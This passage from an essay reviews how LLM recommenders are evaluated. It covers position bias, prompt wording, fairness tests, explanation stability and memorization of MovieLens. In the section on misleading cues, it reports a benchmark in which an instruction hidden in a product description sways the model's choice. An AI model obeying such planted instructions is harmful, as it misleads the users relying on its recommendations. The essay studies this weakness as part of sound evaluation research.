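Using random wrong answers is a bigger limitation. Zhaohui Wang (2026), in *The Recall Ceiling of LLM Recommendation Reranking*, tested LLMs on candidates that a conventional recommender had retrieved from the catalogue. On three Amazon datasets, the retriever missed the hidden item for 92% to 98% of users. No prompt can fix those cases, because the model can't rank an item that isn't on its list. The LLMs' nDCG@10 was 92% to 95% lower than in tests where the list always included the hidden item.

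Wang tried three prompting strategies and models of many sizes, and found no statistically significant improvement over simple collaborative filtering on these datasets. The models included DeepSeek-V4, released in April 2026. With thinking mode on, the Pro version did significantly worse than collaborative filtering on films (by 43%) and cost about 37 times as much to run as with it off. This fits the earlier result for Claude.

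However, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference between prompts, because the hidden item reached the LLM for only about 10 to 40 of the 500 users tested per dataset. Wang also doesn't claim that the result holds for commercial systems with better retrieval and richer data. The experiment does show that a gain of 0.08 on a ten-item test is a poor predictor of the gain in a full system, where most failures may happen before the LLM receives any input.

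### The same words with the candidates in another order

Candidates have no natural order, but a prompt has to list them in some order. *Large Language Models are Not Stable Recommender Systems* (2023) was an early paper on the resulting position bias, in which an item's place in the prompt affects its place in the ranking.

Jiang and colleagues measured position bias in seven LLMs on four datasets, using lists of 20 candidates. They compared accuracy when the hidden item was in a random place with accuracy when it was always first, and expressed the gap as a difference of logarithms. For GPT-3.5's Hit@5 on beauty products, the difference was 0.52. If the logarithms are natural, moving the item to the front reduced misses from 47% of users to about 28%. With retrieved candidates, the difference fell to 0.23, or about 20% fewer misses. The conventional models they tested with retrieved candidates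 scored zero.

Bito, Ren and He (2025), in *Evaluating Position Bias in Large Language Model Recommendations*, reversed the order of the candidates and compared the two rankings that Llama 3.3 70B produced. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of items in the same order and −1 if they disagree on every pair:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in opposite orders}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

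On MovieLens, tau was 0.67 for lists of ten films and 0.47 for lists of 30. Reversing the prompt swapped about 7 of the 45 pairs in a short list and about 115 of the 435 pairs in a long one. Randomness in the model's replies explains some of this, but probably not most of it. For one set of ten-film lists that stayed in the same order between runs, repeated rankings agreed at 0.90, compared with 0.71 for shuffled lists.

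In a second paper, *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, Bito, Ren and He (2026) gave three small models retrieved candidates instead of random ones and shuffled each list 20 times. They read the rankings directly from the probabilities that the models assigned to the candidates' labels, so the same prompt always gave the same ranking. With 25 candidates, the average tau between shuffles was still only 0.58 to 0.70.

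The direction of the bias varies. Jiang and colleagues found that most models favoured items near the front, but Mistral favoured later positions on music data. In the 2026 experiment, a small Llama model also favoured later positions. *Ranked by Position* (2026) reports that one model gave irrelevant items their best ranks when they appeared a little before the middle of the list. Moving an item through the list shifted its average rank by up to 3.09 places, but by only 0.06 places in a model designed to ignore order. Longer lists seem to strengthen the bias towards the front. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) found that models' choices moved towards earlier options as the number of options grew, even though the right answers were evenly spread.

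In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), however, most models showed little position bias when choosing one item from a randomly ordered set, and less than human participants did. This doesn't contradict the ranking experiments, because choosing one item is easier than ranking 25, but it is a reason not to assume that every LLM has a severe bias in every task.

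Averaging hides the effect of candidate order in an ordinary benchmark. If the benchmark places the hidden item at random, the order helps some users and hurts others, and the average score looks stable. A deployed system may instead list candidates in a systematic order, such as by the retriever's score, so the same items benefit every time.

Repeated ranking can reduce the effect. In Bito and colleagues' 2025 method, the model picks one item, that item is removed from the list, and the process repeats until the list is empty. With 30 films, this raised tau from 0.47 to 0.69 and nDCG@5 from 0.40 to 0.45. With 30 books, tau rose from 0.47 to 0.65, but nDCG@5 fell from 0.52 to 0.42. The method also takes 30 requests to rank 30 items.

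Accuracy and consistency conflicted even more sharply in the 2026 experiment. One method, STELLA, estimates a model's position bias and corrects for it. With Mistral on MovieLens, it raised Hit@5 from 0.479 to 0.549 but lowered tau from 0.63 to 0.06, meaning that shuffling the candidates produced an almost unrelated ranking. STELLA had the best Hit@5 and the worst consistency for all three models on both datasets, so a developer who compared the methods only by Hit@5 would pick the least consistent one in every case.

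### How much history to include

Ranking accuracy also depends on how much of the user's history the prompt includes. Jiang and colleagues varied the number of past items and found that the latest two brought most of the improvement. The LLMs' accuracy often peaked with fewer than ten items, while conventional models kept improving as the history grew. With only one or two past items, the best LLMs beat the conventional models. On MovieLens, two small LLMs did worse with any history than with none.

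In Kusano and colleagues' results, a much longer user record also brought no visible advantage. With the plain prompt, GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.460 for light users and 0.456 for heavy users. The comparison is loose because the two groups are different people.

An LLM can therefore appear to beat a conventional recommender on a benchmark of mostly new users, who have short histories, but lose to it on one of mostly long-standing customers. The LLMs in these tests are old, and newer models handle long texts much better, so accuracy may no longer peak at histories of fewer than ten items.

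### Real sensitivity or crude scoring?

In *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), Hua, Tang and colleagues argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how researchers score answers. They tested seven models on six benchmarks of questions and mathematics problems, with 12 prompt templates for each. Standard scoring methods look for a particular string of text or compare the probabilities of fixed answer options. If a new template leads a model to phrase a correct answer differently, these methods can mark it wrong.

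On a set of science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy under standard scoring ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across prompt templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When another LLM judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one, the standard deviation fell to 0.005. On mathematics problems, where standard scoring already counted equivalent expressions as correct, model rankings were stable under both kinds of scoring.

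Some sensitivity remained. Human annotators checked a sample of answers and found that 73% of questions got the same verdict under all 12 templates. For the rest, whether the answer was right depended on the template.

The objection is weaker for a ranking of numbered items, because a list such as "4, 9, 8" has no synonyms. Scores for GPT-4.1-mini and Llama varied by 0.08 and 0.06 across Kusano and colleagues' 21 prompts. Misread answers can't explain those differences, because both models returned usable rankings almost every time under every prompt.

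The objection does apply where models fail to return a full list. Under Step-Back, Amazon Nova Lite failed on 39.6% of requests, and the researchers filled the gaps with random rankings. If the random rankings scored the expected 0.21, the remaining requests must have averaged about 0.44, well above the plain prompt's 0.389. Step-Back's low score of 0.348 may reflect missing answers rather than worse recommendations, although the failed requests may also have been harder. GPT-4o-mini had a similar problem with ReAct, returning three or fewer items for more than a fifth of requests. Customers would care about these failures, but they are a different fault from poor judgement and need a different fix.

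Matching matters more when models answer with titles. In *Learning Robust Personalized Prompts for LLM-Driven Sequential Recommendation*, Zheng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked several 2026 models to choose one item from 20. On music data, only 60% of GPT-5.4's answers counted as valid. Of those, 41% were correct, compared with 27% for the best conventional recommender. Counting invalid answers as wrong lowered GPT-5.4's score to 25%, below the conventional recommender's. Claude Opus 4.6 showed the same pattern.

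Jiang and colleagues found that GPT-4o, a much older model, invented fewer than 1% of its titles, so GPT-5.4 can probably copy a title from a short list. GPT-5.4's low rate of valid answers is probably due largely to the prompt or the matching rules, and the conclusion about which recommender is better probably depends heavily on them too.

Bito and colleagues found large effects of candidate order in two experiments. The 2025 experiment used written rankings, which a program can misread. The 2026 experiment used probabilities, which avoids misreading, but Hua and colleagues also count probability scoring among the methods that exaggerate sensitivity. Since misread text can't explain the second result, position bias in rankings looks mostly real, at least in the models Bito and colleagues tested.

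### How many prompts a comparison needs

An obvious remedy is to test several prompts and report the average and the range. How many are enough depends on the size of the difference that researchers want to detect. Across the 21 prompts in Kusano and colleagues' main test, the gap between Llama and GPT-4.1-mini had a standard deviation of about 0.021. If researchers draw $m$ prompts at random from a similar pool, the standard error that comes from the choice of prompts is

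$$\frac{0.021}{\sqrt{m}}.$$

By the usual rule of two standard errors, detecting a gap of 0.02 in nDCG@3 takes about five prompts, and detecting a gap of 0.01 takes about 18. Many papers compare models using a single prompt, in which case a gap smaller than about 0.04 could be an effect of the wording. These numbers are a rough guide because they come from one pair of models and a pool of rather different prompts.

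Adding prompts doesn't make up for having too few test cases. In *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, Du, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared 20 prompts on small samples of mathematics and general-knowledge questions. Bad prompts were easy to identify, but the order of the good ones was mostly noise. With Phi-3-mini and samples of 200 mathematics problems, the prompt rankings had an average correlation of 0.91, yet two samples agreed on the best prompt only 20% of the time. With Mistral and samples of 200 general-knowledge questions, each of the five samples had a different best prompt.

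Du and colleagues suggest choosing the prompt with the highest lower confidence bound, which is the prompt's average score minus a penalty for variation between samples. This is at best a modest improvement over choosing the prompt with the highest average. On held-out samples, it did better in 6 of 18 settings, worse in 4 and the same in 8. To compare models, it is safer to average over prompts than to pick a single best one. If researchers tune a prompt for each model, they need to choose it on one set of users and report results on another.

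Running many prompts on every user takes a lot of computation, since 21 prompts and 1,600 users require 33,600 rankings per model. PromptEval reduces this by using patterns shared across prompts and questions to estimate unmeasured scores. According to *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026), it accurately estimated the spread of scores over 100 prompts on a general-knowledge benchmark with about as much computation as two ordinary evaluations, or roughly 2% of the full amount. A similar reduction for recommendations would make multi-prompt tests practical, but it would depend on whether scores for users vary across prompts as predictably as scores for exam questions do.

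### Training models to depend less on wording

Developers can also train a model on several phrasings of each task. Sadrieh (2026) compared ways of doing this in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, using four models on general language tasks. On average, 54% of the variation in results for individual examples came from particular combinations of prompt and example, and few prompts were best or worst for everything. Rewording a recommender's prompt could therefore leave its average accuracy unchanged while many users get better or worse lists. This also matters for fairness tests that compare lists between groups.

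Mixing varied phrasings into the training data raised average accuracy the most, but didn't reliably make individual answers more consistent. Sadrieh traces part of the problem to conflicting updates. For 57% of the model's parameters, updates from at least two phrasings went in opposite directions, and averaging them cancelled about a fifth of their size. He instead finds the majority direction for each parameter and averages only the updates that agree with it. On fully fine-tuned models, this nearly halved the variation between prompts on individual examples, with little loss of accuracy.

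Zheng and colleagues' system, LRPRec, replaces the written instructions with trained vectors. It converts a handwritten prompt into the vectors that the LLM uses to represent words, then adjusts them through training while leaving the LLM unchanged. A penalty keeps them close to the original prompt. The system also adds a vector that summarises each user's history. The table gives the share of users for whom the system chose the right item from 20, with invalid answers counted as wrong.

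| Dataset | Best handwritten prompt | Learned prompt, same for everyone | Learned prompt plus user summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens (films) | 0.446 | 0.450 | 0.495 |
| Steam (games) | 0.503 | 0.507 | 0.541 |
| Last.fm (music) | 0.459 | 0.461 | 0.502 |

Nearly all of LRPRec's improvement in accuracy comes from the user summary. Learning the prompt accounts for at most a tenth, although Zheng and colleagues present the result as a solution to sensitivity to wording. Their evidence on stability is more relevant. LRPRec reached similar accuracy from four differently worded starting prompts, while accuracy varied noticeably with handwritten versions of the same four.

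They also fine-tuned ordinary LLM-based recommenders on one of the four prompts and tested them on all four. Every model did best with the prompt it was trained on, even though all four specified the same task. A benchmark that reuses the training prompt therefore tests such a model with the wording it handles best.

LRPRec removes this dependence for instructions that the developer writes. It was tested on histories and candidate lists without user requests, so its stability doesn't carry over to a shopping assistant whose customers type their own requests.

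## Prompt experiments: how wording changes verdicts on fairness and explanations

The most common fairness test for LLM-based recommenders is to change a few words in the prompt and treat a change in the recommended list as a warning sign. Harmless rewording can also change the list, so the results are hard to interpret.

### The standard fairness test

In *Is ChatGPT Fair for Recommendation?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced this test as a benchmark called FaiRLLM. For each of 500 popular singers and 500 film directors, they sent ChatGPT a neutral prompt in which a fan of that person asks for 20 titles. They then sent the same prompt with a description added, so that "a fan" became, for example, "an African fan". The descriptions covered eight sensitive attributes, including age, gender, race, religion and continent.

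They compared each list with the neutral one, using Jaccard similarity and two scores that also consider rank. Let $\overline{\text{Sim}}(a)$ be the average similarity when the prompt contains description $a$. The main fairness metric, the sensitive-to-neutral similarity range (SNSR), is the gap between the most and least similar groups:

$$\text{SNSR} = \max_a \overline{\text{Sim}}(a) - \min_a \overline{\text{Sim}}(a).$$

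A second metric, SNSV, is the standard deviation of the same averages. Zhang and colleagues describe the group with the lowest similarity as disadvantaged, which assumes that everybody should get the neutral list.

For films, the average Jaccard similarity to the neutral list ranged from 0.33 to 0.49 across racial descriptions, so the lists shared about 10 to 13 of 20 films with the neutral one. The SNSR was 0.166. For music, the lists for every racial description shared about 17 of 20 songs with the neutral list, and the SNSR was only 0.017.

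The researchers also checked whether the result depended on spelling and language, but only for continents. The order of the groups stayed the same in these checks, although the size of the scores changed. Misspellings such as "Afrian" moved the list further from the neutral one than misspellings of "American" did. With Chinese prompts, lists for African and Asian users differed more from the neutral list than lists for American users did, but overall similarity for films fell sharply because ChatGPT mixed Chinese and English titles.

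SNSR can also miss large differences. Suppose the neutral list is films 1 to 5, a woman's list is 1, 2, 6, 7 and 8, and a man's list is 3, 4, 9, 10 and 11. Each shares two films with the neutral list, so both similarities are 0.25 and the SNSR is zero, although the man's and woman's lists have no films in common. *Can Fairness Be Prompted?* (2026) reports a real case of this kind in news recommendation, where SNSR was close to zero for age because lists with and without an age in the prompt hardly overlapped.

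### Why a changed list is not proof of unfairness

Almost any small edit to a prompt can change the output, so a changed list may not be due to bias or legitimate personalisation. If a user asks for ten films and a researcher then sends three more versions of the request, the lists may differ only because the wording changed.

| Second prompt | Films replaced | Jaccard similarity to the first list |
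|---|---|---|
| Identical to the first | 2 | 8/12 = 0.67 |
| Adds "devoted" before "fan" | 3 | 7/13 = 0.54 |
| Adds "female" before "fan" | 4 | 6/14 = 0.43 |

The standard test would report only the last row. But if these numbers are typical, two of the four replacements would happen with no change to the prompt, a third would happen after adding almost any adjective, and only the fourth is an effect of the stated gender. Whether the fourth is unfair depends on whether the user prefers the new film to the one it replaced.

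A fairness test needs two controls, one that repeats the neutral prompt and one that rewords it harmlessly, to measure how much the list changes anyway. Zhang and colleagues report neither. They set ChatGPT's temperature to zero, which makes the model choose the most probable next word each time and removes most of the randomness between runs. Repeating the prompt is therefore less informative, but adding a word can still change the list, so the harmless rewording is still necessary.

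Comparing groups with each other avoids part of the problem, since random changes should lower every group's similarity by about the same amount. But noise alone usually produces some gap between the highest and lowest group averages. Suppose ChatGPT treated the four racial descriptions identically, and similarity varied randomly from singer to singer with a standard deviation of 0.2. Each average over 500 singers would have a standard error of about 0.009, and the SNSR would be about 0.018. Under these assumptions, chance alone could produce the gap of 0.017 for music.

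The gap of 0.166 for films is much too large for that. It could still partly reflect odd wording, because one of the descriptions was "yellow", and a phrase as strange as "a yellow fan" might change the recommendations regardless of what it implies about the user. Comparing it with an equally strange but irrelevant phrase would help test this.

### Comparing lists with what users liked

*CFaiRLLM* (Deldjoo and Di Noia, 2024) objects that FaiRLLM treats all personalisation as unfair. It instead tests whether the two lists match the user's real preferences equally well. It uses the MovieLens and Last.fm datasets, which contain users' histories, and counts the recommended items that also appear in the user's record of preferences.

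In one example from CFaiRLLM, a woman likes comedies and action films from 1977 to 1998. When the prompt mentions her gender, most of the recommended films change, so FaiRLLM would report a problem. CFaiRLLM counts the treatment as fair because the old and new lists each contain two films that match her preferences. When the prompt describes her as both a teenager and female, the list stays close to the one from the neutral prompt but contains no films that match her preferences. FaiRLLM would report little unfairness here, while CFaiRLLM counts the treatment as unfair.

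In one set of experiments, combining attributes such as age and gender widened the gaps between groups, especially for music. Testing attributes one at a time would miss this effect.

How well CFaiRLLM separates unfairness from useful personalisation depends on how accurately the log records users' preferences. The survey *Rethinking Fairness in LLM-Based Recommender Systems* (2026) similarly argues that preference-based tests reflect users' welfare better but depend on accurate estimates of what users want. For example, if an earlier recommender showed women mostly romances, the log will contain many romances that women watched, and a model that repeats the stereotype will score well.

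Counting matches also doesn't remove random variation. If each of five recommendations has a 20% chance of matching, a list has no matches about a third of the time and two or more about a quarter of the time. A difference of two matches for a single user is therefore weak evidence, so the method needs many users as well as a control.

Rewording a prompt can change the list of recommendations without changing its accuracy much. In *Can Fairness Be Prompted?*, adding a sensitive attribute to prompts for job recommendations changed a text-based accuracy score by only 0.02 on average. Instructions to avoid bias also had no clear effect on accuracy.

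### Other models and descriptions of personality

*FairEval* (Sah, Lian and colleagues, 2025) repeated the FaiRLLM test on GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash with 1,000 directors, 1,000 musicians and lists of 25. The table gives SNSR based on Jaccard similarity. A higher number means a larger gap between groups.

| Attribute | GPT-4o, films | Gemini, films | GPT-4o, music | Gemini, music |
|---|---|---|---|---|
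| Religion | 0.119 | 0.260 | 0.190 | 0.348 |
| Race | 0.118 | 0.071 | 0.024 | 0.074 |
| Gender | 0.048 | 0.035 | 0.042 | 0.039 |

Gemini has larger gaps than GPT-4o for religion in both films and music. For race, GPT-4o has the larger gap in films and Gemini has the larger gap in music. A benchmark that tested race only in films would therefore rank the two models in the opposite order from one that tested race only in music.

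Gemini's music lists changed much more for some religions than for others, and the gap is too large to dismiss as noise. With one religious description, the list kept only about 3 of the 25 songs in the neutral list, while with the description that changed it least, it kept about 15. This doesn't show that the new songs were worse.

Some of the other published numbers are unusable. Gemini's film results on one of the rank-based scores match FaiRLLM's 2023 music results for ChatGPT to four decimal places, almost certainly because of a copying error.

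Sah and colleagues also tried misspelled descriptions and prompts in French. On a rank-based score of similarity to the neutral list, GPT-4o stayed above 0.72 and Gemini fell as low as 0.59. These scores suggest that Gemini's output is less stable, but they don't show whether the same groups remained furthest from the neutral list.

To test for bias between personality types, the paper adds a score equal to 1 minus the average deviation in similarity across personality descriptions. GPT-4o scored between 0.976 and 0.997, and Gemini between 0.944 and 0.991. High scores are easy to get on this scale. If half the descriptions gave a similarity of 0.3 and half gave 0.4, the score would be 0.95. A model that replaced the whole list whenever a user mentioned any personality trait would score a perfect 1, because its similarity would always be zero.

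*PerFairX* (Sah, 2025) tests whether describing a user's personality makes recommendations less fair to demographic groups. It compares ChatGPT and DeepSeek on films and music, using a neutral request for 15 popular titles for a general audience and a second that describes the user, for example as an introvert who likes thoughtful, emotional stories. It measures demographic disparity as the difference between two groups' chances of getting a recommendation, on a scale from 0 to 1.

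| Model and domain | Neutral prompt | Personality prompt |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, films | 0.679 | 0.825 |
| DeepSeek, films | 0.237 | 0.726 |
| ChatGPT, music | 0.642 | 0.801 |
| DeepSeek, music | 0.255 | 0.711 |

Sah concludes that personalisation improves the fit with users' personalities but often increases disparity. The neutral-prompt results give a reason to doubt the second finding. The published neutral prompt says nothing about the user, so ChatGPT could not tell men from women, yet its disparity for films was still 0.679. That disparity can only come from random variation or from the way the metric works. The neutral prompt is in effect an accidental same-prompt control, and it produced most of the disparity that ChatGPT showed with the personality prompt.

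The sample is also tiny, with five user profiles in each domain, so a demographic group may contain only one or two people. The comparison of models is unreliable too, because the text describes ChatGPT as slightly fairer at group level, but DeepSeek has the lower disparity in all four comparisons. About the only safe conclusion is that the lists changed a great deal, since those from the neutral and personality prompts had a Jaccard similarity of only 0.18 to 0.25. A large change is expected when one prompt asks for popular titles and the other for something to suit an introvert.

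### Changing the training data instead of the prompt

If fairness scores depend on the prompt, developers might try to reduce that dependence by changing the model's training data. Goksu, Yilmaz and Gunduz Oguducu (2026), in *Preprocessing Choices in Fine-Tuning Data Matter*, tried this with Llama-3-8B and the MovieLens ratings of 4,995 users. They fine-tuned the model on 99,900 examples of users' histories and later choices, and restricted its output to films in the catalogue. They then asked for ten films per user, hiding the last film each user had liked to test whether the model would recommend it.

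The largest gain in accuracy came from using the original MovieLens title format, which lists the article last, as in "Matrix, The (1999)". Hit@10 was 12.47% with this format and 10.67% when the researchers moved the article to the front, as in "The Matrix (1999)". They suggest that moving the article makes too many titles begin with the same word. The model generates a title one token at a time, and after the change 18% of the catalogue started with the same token.

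They started from the version with original titles and gave men and women, or younger and older users, equal numbers of training examples. In another version, they added 7,683 questions and answers about genres and plots. The accuracy gap in the table is the difference in Hit@10 between two groups when the prompt doesn't mention the attribute.

| Training data | Hit@10 | Gender: accuracy gap (points) | Gender: SNSR | Age: accuracy gap (points) | Age: SNSR |
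|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original titles | 12.47% | 0.45 | 0.052 | 0.69 | 0.002 |
| Balanced by gender | 11.32% | 1.21 | 0.064 | – | – |
| Balanced by age | 12.39% | – | – | 0.38 | 0.008 |
| Film facts added | 12.24% | 0.10 | 0.029 | 0.32 | 0.012 |

Balancing by gender made every measure worse. It took about 36 examples from each woman and about 14 from each man, so the model may have learned too much from a small number of women's histories. Balancing by age narrowed the accuracy gap but increased SNSR. Adding film facts narrowed both accuracy gaps, but it reduced SNSR for gender and increased it for age.

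However, with 3,620 men and 1,375 women, the standard error of the gender gap in accuracy is about one percentage point. The gender gaps, which range from 0.10 to 1.21, are all compatible with no real difference between men and women, and the age gaps are likewise compatible with no real difference. The researchers also trained each version only once, so the order could change in another run. The results are better evidence that these metrics can disagree than that any change made the recommender fairer.

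Prompt augmentation, or training on many phrasings of the same request, did help with ordinary rewording. The training used 37 phrasings, some with spelling mistakes. Across five test prompts, the gap between the best and worst Hit@10 fell from 2.18 percentage points to 0.26, and the average Jaccard similarity between lists rose from 0.68 to 0.75. Accuracy rose slightly, from 9.89% to 10.67%. Goksu and colleagues used augmentation in every version they tested for demographic sensitivity, so their results don't show whether it also reduces the effect of stating a user's gender or age.

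The same experiment comes close to providing the missing control. Even after augmentation, the recommendations before and after harmless rewording had a Jaccard similarity of 0.75. With the original titles, the similarity was 0.83 when the user's gender was added and 0.82 when age was added. In lists of ten, rewording replaced about 1.4 films and stating the gender replaced about 0.9. The comparison is imperfect because the two tests used different title formats, and some rewordings changed more of the prompt than adding a single description did. Still, a researcher who saw only the 0.83 might attribute to gender a change no larger than ordinary rewording can produce.

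### Explanations when the user's history changes

Recommenders also use LLMs to explain their choices, and an explanation that changes for no good reason could mislead users about why they are seeing an item. *RobustExplain* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests for such changes by altering the user's history while keeping the recommended item and the request the same. It adds random items, shuffles the order, mixes in unusual categories, replaces some items with ones from other categories, or deletes details such as ratings, each at five levels of severity.

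They used invented shopping data and four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For 20 users, each model wrote explanations from the original history and from 25 altered versions, giving 500 comparisons per model. The robustness score is a weighted average of four measures of how similar the two texts are:

- Overlap in all words, which averaged 0.60.
- Overlap in keywords, which averaged 0.48.
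- Overlap in short sequences of words, which averaged 0.38.
- Similarity in length, which averaged 0.71.

The overall average was 0.51. The largest model scored 0.53 and the two smallest 0.49. The score measures shared wording, so an average of 0.51 doesn't mean that half the explanations changed or were wrong. The experiment didn't test whether any explanation was true.

Word overlap is a poor measure of similarity in meaning. "You often buy running shoes" and "Jogging footwear dominates your purchases" give the same reason but share no words, so their word-overlap score is 0. "This film suits your love of comedies" and "This film ignores your love of comedies" have opposite meanings but score 0.86.

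Some changes to an explanation are also correct. In one published example, the original explanation cited the user's recent trend towards summer clothing. After the researchers shuffled the dates, the model cited overall fashion preferences instead. The shuffled history no longer supported a claim about a recent trend, so the model was right to drop it, but this lowered its score. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a score near 0.5 is not in itself a failure, because explanations should change when preferences really do.

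The severity of the change made almost no difference to the average score, which was 0.533 for the mildest changes and 0.524 for the most severe. If the altered histories were causing most of the variation, severe changes should have had a much larger effect. Perhaps the models word their explanations differently each time. Generating a second explanation from the unchanged history would test this, but the paper reports no such control. If that second explanation also scored about 0.53, the reported scores would be almost no evidence of how robust the models are to noisy histories.

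### Misleading cues beside worse options

Most of these tests lack a correct answer, so they can't show whether a change made the recommendation worse. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem with its benchmark, BiasRecBench. Each task has about five options, one of which is better than the others by a known margin. In the shopping tasks, the best product meets every requirement in the request, and each of the others misses one. The researchers add a misleading cue to one of the worse options and count how often the model still picks the best one.

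There are 200 tasks in each of three areas: shopping, recruitment and choosing academic papers. The table gives error rates before and after adding two of the most damaging cues: a claim that a product had sold more than 10,000 units and a famous institution's name on a paper.

| Model | Shopping, no cue | Shopping, sales claim | Papers, no cue | Papers, famous institution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
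| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.0% | 44.5% | 5.0% | 43.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.5% | 37.5% | 7.5% | 40.0% |
| GPT-4o | 14.0% | 33.5% | 6.0% | 16.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10.5% | 29.0% | 15.0% | 32.0% |

Other cues affected only some models. Hiding an instruction to choose a product in that product's description raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's error rate from 13.5% to 59.5% but slightly lowered Gemini 3 Pro's. Moving a worse option to the beginning or end of the list changed accuracy by at most 3.5 percentage points, a much smaller effect than in experiments that rank 25 items.

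Small effects in this benchmark aren't reliable. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on shopping tasks without a cue ranges from 72% to 94% across rows of the published results, far more than chance would produce with 200 identical tasks. Most of the increases in the table are too large for this variation to explain.

A harder objection is that high sales or a well-known institution may be real evidence of quality. A shopper might sensibly prefer a very popular product that misses a minor requirement. Tang and colleagues define the best option only by the stated requirements, or by reviewers' scores for papers, so some of the "errors" are reasonable judgements based on information the benchmark treats as irrelevant. This objection doesn't apply to hidden instructions, or to sales claims that sellers made up.

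The results also depend on how close the options are. In recruitment tasks where the best candidate met one more criterion than the others, a hidden instruction cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 85% to 61.5%. When the best candidate met two more criteria, accuracy stayed at 99% with or without the instruction. A benchmark full of easy choices would therefore make GPT-4o look immune to such instructions. Tang and colleagues deliberately used close choices, so their error rates don't estimate how often a deployed assistant makes such mistakes.

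A sentence in the prompt can also change the verdict. Warning GPT-4o about misleading cues and telling it to focus on quality reduced the loss of accuracy from sales claims from 19.5 to 8.5 percentage points. In recruitment, it eliminated the loss from hidden instructions. The problem therefore depends partly on the prompt, and a test without the warning would underestimate the robustness of a product that includes it.

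### Which verdicts survive a new prompt

LLMs change their recommendations when a user states an identity, and this finding has held up across models and languages. *Fair on the Surface?* (Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) offers some of the broadest evidence. It swapped gender, age and race in prompts for six open models, which recommended films, books and games. On a scale where 0 means identical rankings and 1 means no overlap, most results fell between 0.40 and 0.98.

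They also compared the model's internal representations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt, and found that these often changed little when the recommendations changed a lot. The relationship stayed weak across three styles of prompt, although the size of the scores varied modestly. Making a model's representations look less sensitive to gender doesn't necessarily make its recommendations more stable. In one model, suppressing the internal signal for gender reduced the internal change nearly eightfold, but the change in film recommendations rose from 0.36 to 0.76.

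More specific verdicts are less dependable. In Lu and colleagues' results, swapping race changed film lists more than swapping gender did (0.71 versus 0.45 on average), but for games, swapping gender had the larger effect (0.68 versus 0.41). Changing the domain also reversed the comparison between GPT-4o and Gemini on race. These experiments don't show whether harmless rewording would reverse such comparisons too.

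A proper test would repeat the comparison between groups with many harmless phrasings, as multi-prompt tests of accuracy do, and count how often the worst-off group changes. None of these fairness studies reports that count. FaiRLLM's checks with typos and Chinese come closest, but they cover only one attribute and one old version of ChatGPT. For explanations, RobustExplain used a single request template, so it doesn't show whether its ranking of the four models would hold if the request were worded differently.

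## Tests of leaked data and of the passage of time

The prompt experiments reused public datasets, many of them years older than the models. The text an LLM learned from in pretraining may have included copies of those datasets, so a good score may partly reflect memorization. Tests on old data also can't measure how well a recommender handles newer products and requests.

### What language models remember of MovieLens

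MovieLens-1M consists of three text files listing 3,883 films, 6,040 users and about a million ratings. Di Palma, Merra and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Memorize Recommendation Datasets?*, tested whether nine LLMs could reproduce this data. They told each model to act as the dataset, showed it a few sample records and asked it to complete others. For a film, the model had to give the exact title matching an ID number; for a user, the correct gender, age, occupation and postcode; and for an interaction, the next film in a user's record.

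The researchers also hid 20% of the ratings and asked each model to recommend 50 films based on the rest of a user's history. The last column shows the share of users with at least one hidden film in the top ten.

| Model | Films recalled | Users recalled | Interactions recalled | Hit@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.8% | 16.5% | 9.4% | 0.690 |
| GPT-3.5 turbo | 60.5% | 17.4% | 8.9% | 0.590 |
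| GPT-4o mini | 8.5% | 13.3% | 7.2% | 0.309 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 15.1% | 15.3% | 8.3% | 0.512 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8.0% | 15.8% | 6.8% | 0.515 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.7% | 13.6% | 3.8% | 0.350 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.7% | 5.8% | 2.1% | 0.592 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.7% | 13.3% | 6.2% | 0.298 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.9% | 11.0% | 6.5% | 0.142 |

The best conventional recommender had a Hit@10 of 0.225. Di Palma and colleagues note that, within a model family, models that memorized more tend to recommend better, and warn that memorization may be inflating the scores. But larger models are usually better at most tasks, so size could explain both the memorization and the better recommendations. Of all nine models, Llama 3.3 70B recalled the fewest users and interactions but had the second-best Hit@10, while Llama 3.2 1B recalled three times as many interactions and had the worst Hit@10.

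A model can also remember the film list without knowing the test answers. For example, it can know that film 1 is *Toy Story* without knowing who liked it. Only remembered interactions could reveal a hidden film, and later results cast doubt on the figures for those. Colacicco, Guida and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Approaches for Detecting Memorization of Recommender System Data*, retested the two smallest Llama models with better prompts. They recovered up to 18% of the film records from one and 26% from the other, so the film figures in the table are probably too low. But they recovered less than 0.1% of the user records and ratings, compared with 6% to 13% in the earlier study.

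*Membership Inference Attacks on In-Context Examples in LLM-based Recommender Systems* (2025) describes a simpler check. Three models were given all but the last item in a user's record and had to name the last one. On MovieLens-1M, they succeeded for 0.03% to 0.22% of users, compared with about 0.026% for random guessing. On book and beauty data, they showed no measurable recall.

Neither follow-up tested GPT-4o, so it may have memorised more than this. Di Palma and colleagues' recommendation prompt named the dataset and gave the user's ID number, which would help a model that had memorised that person's ratings. Repeating the test without these two details would show how much they matter.

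### Contaminating a model on purpose

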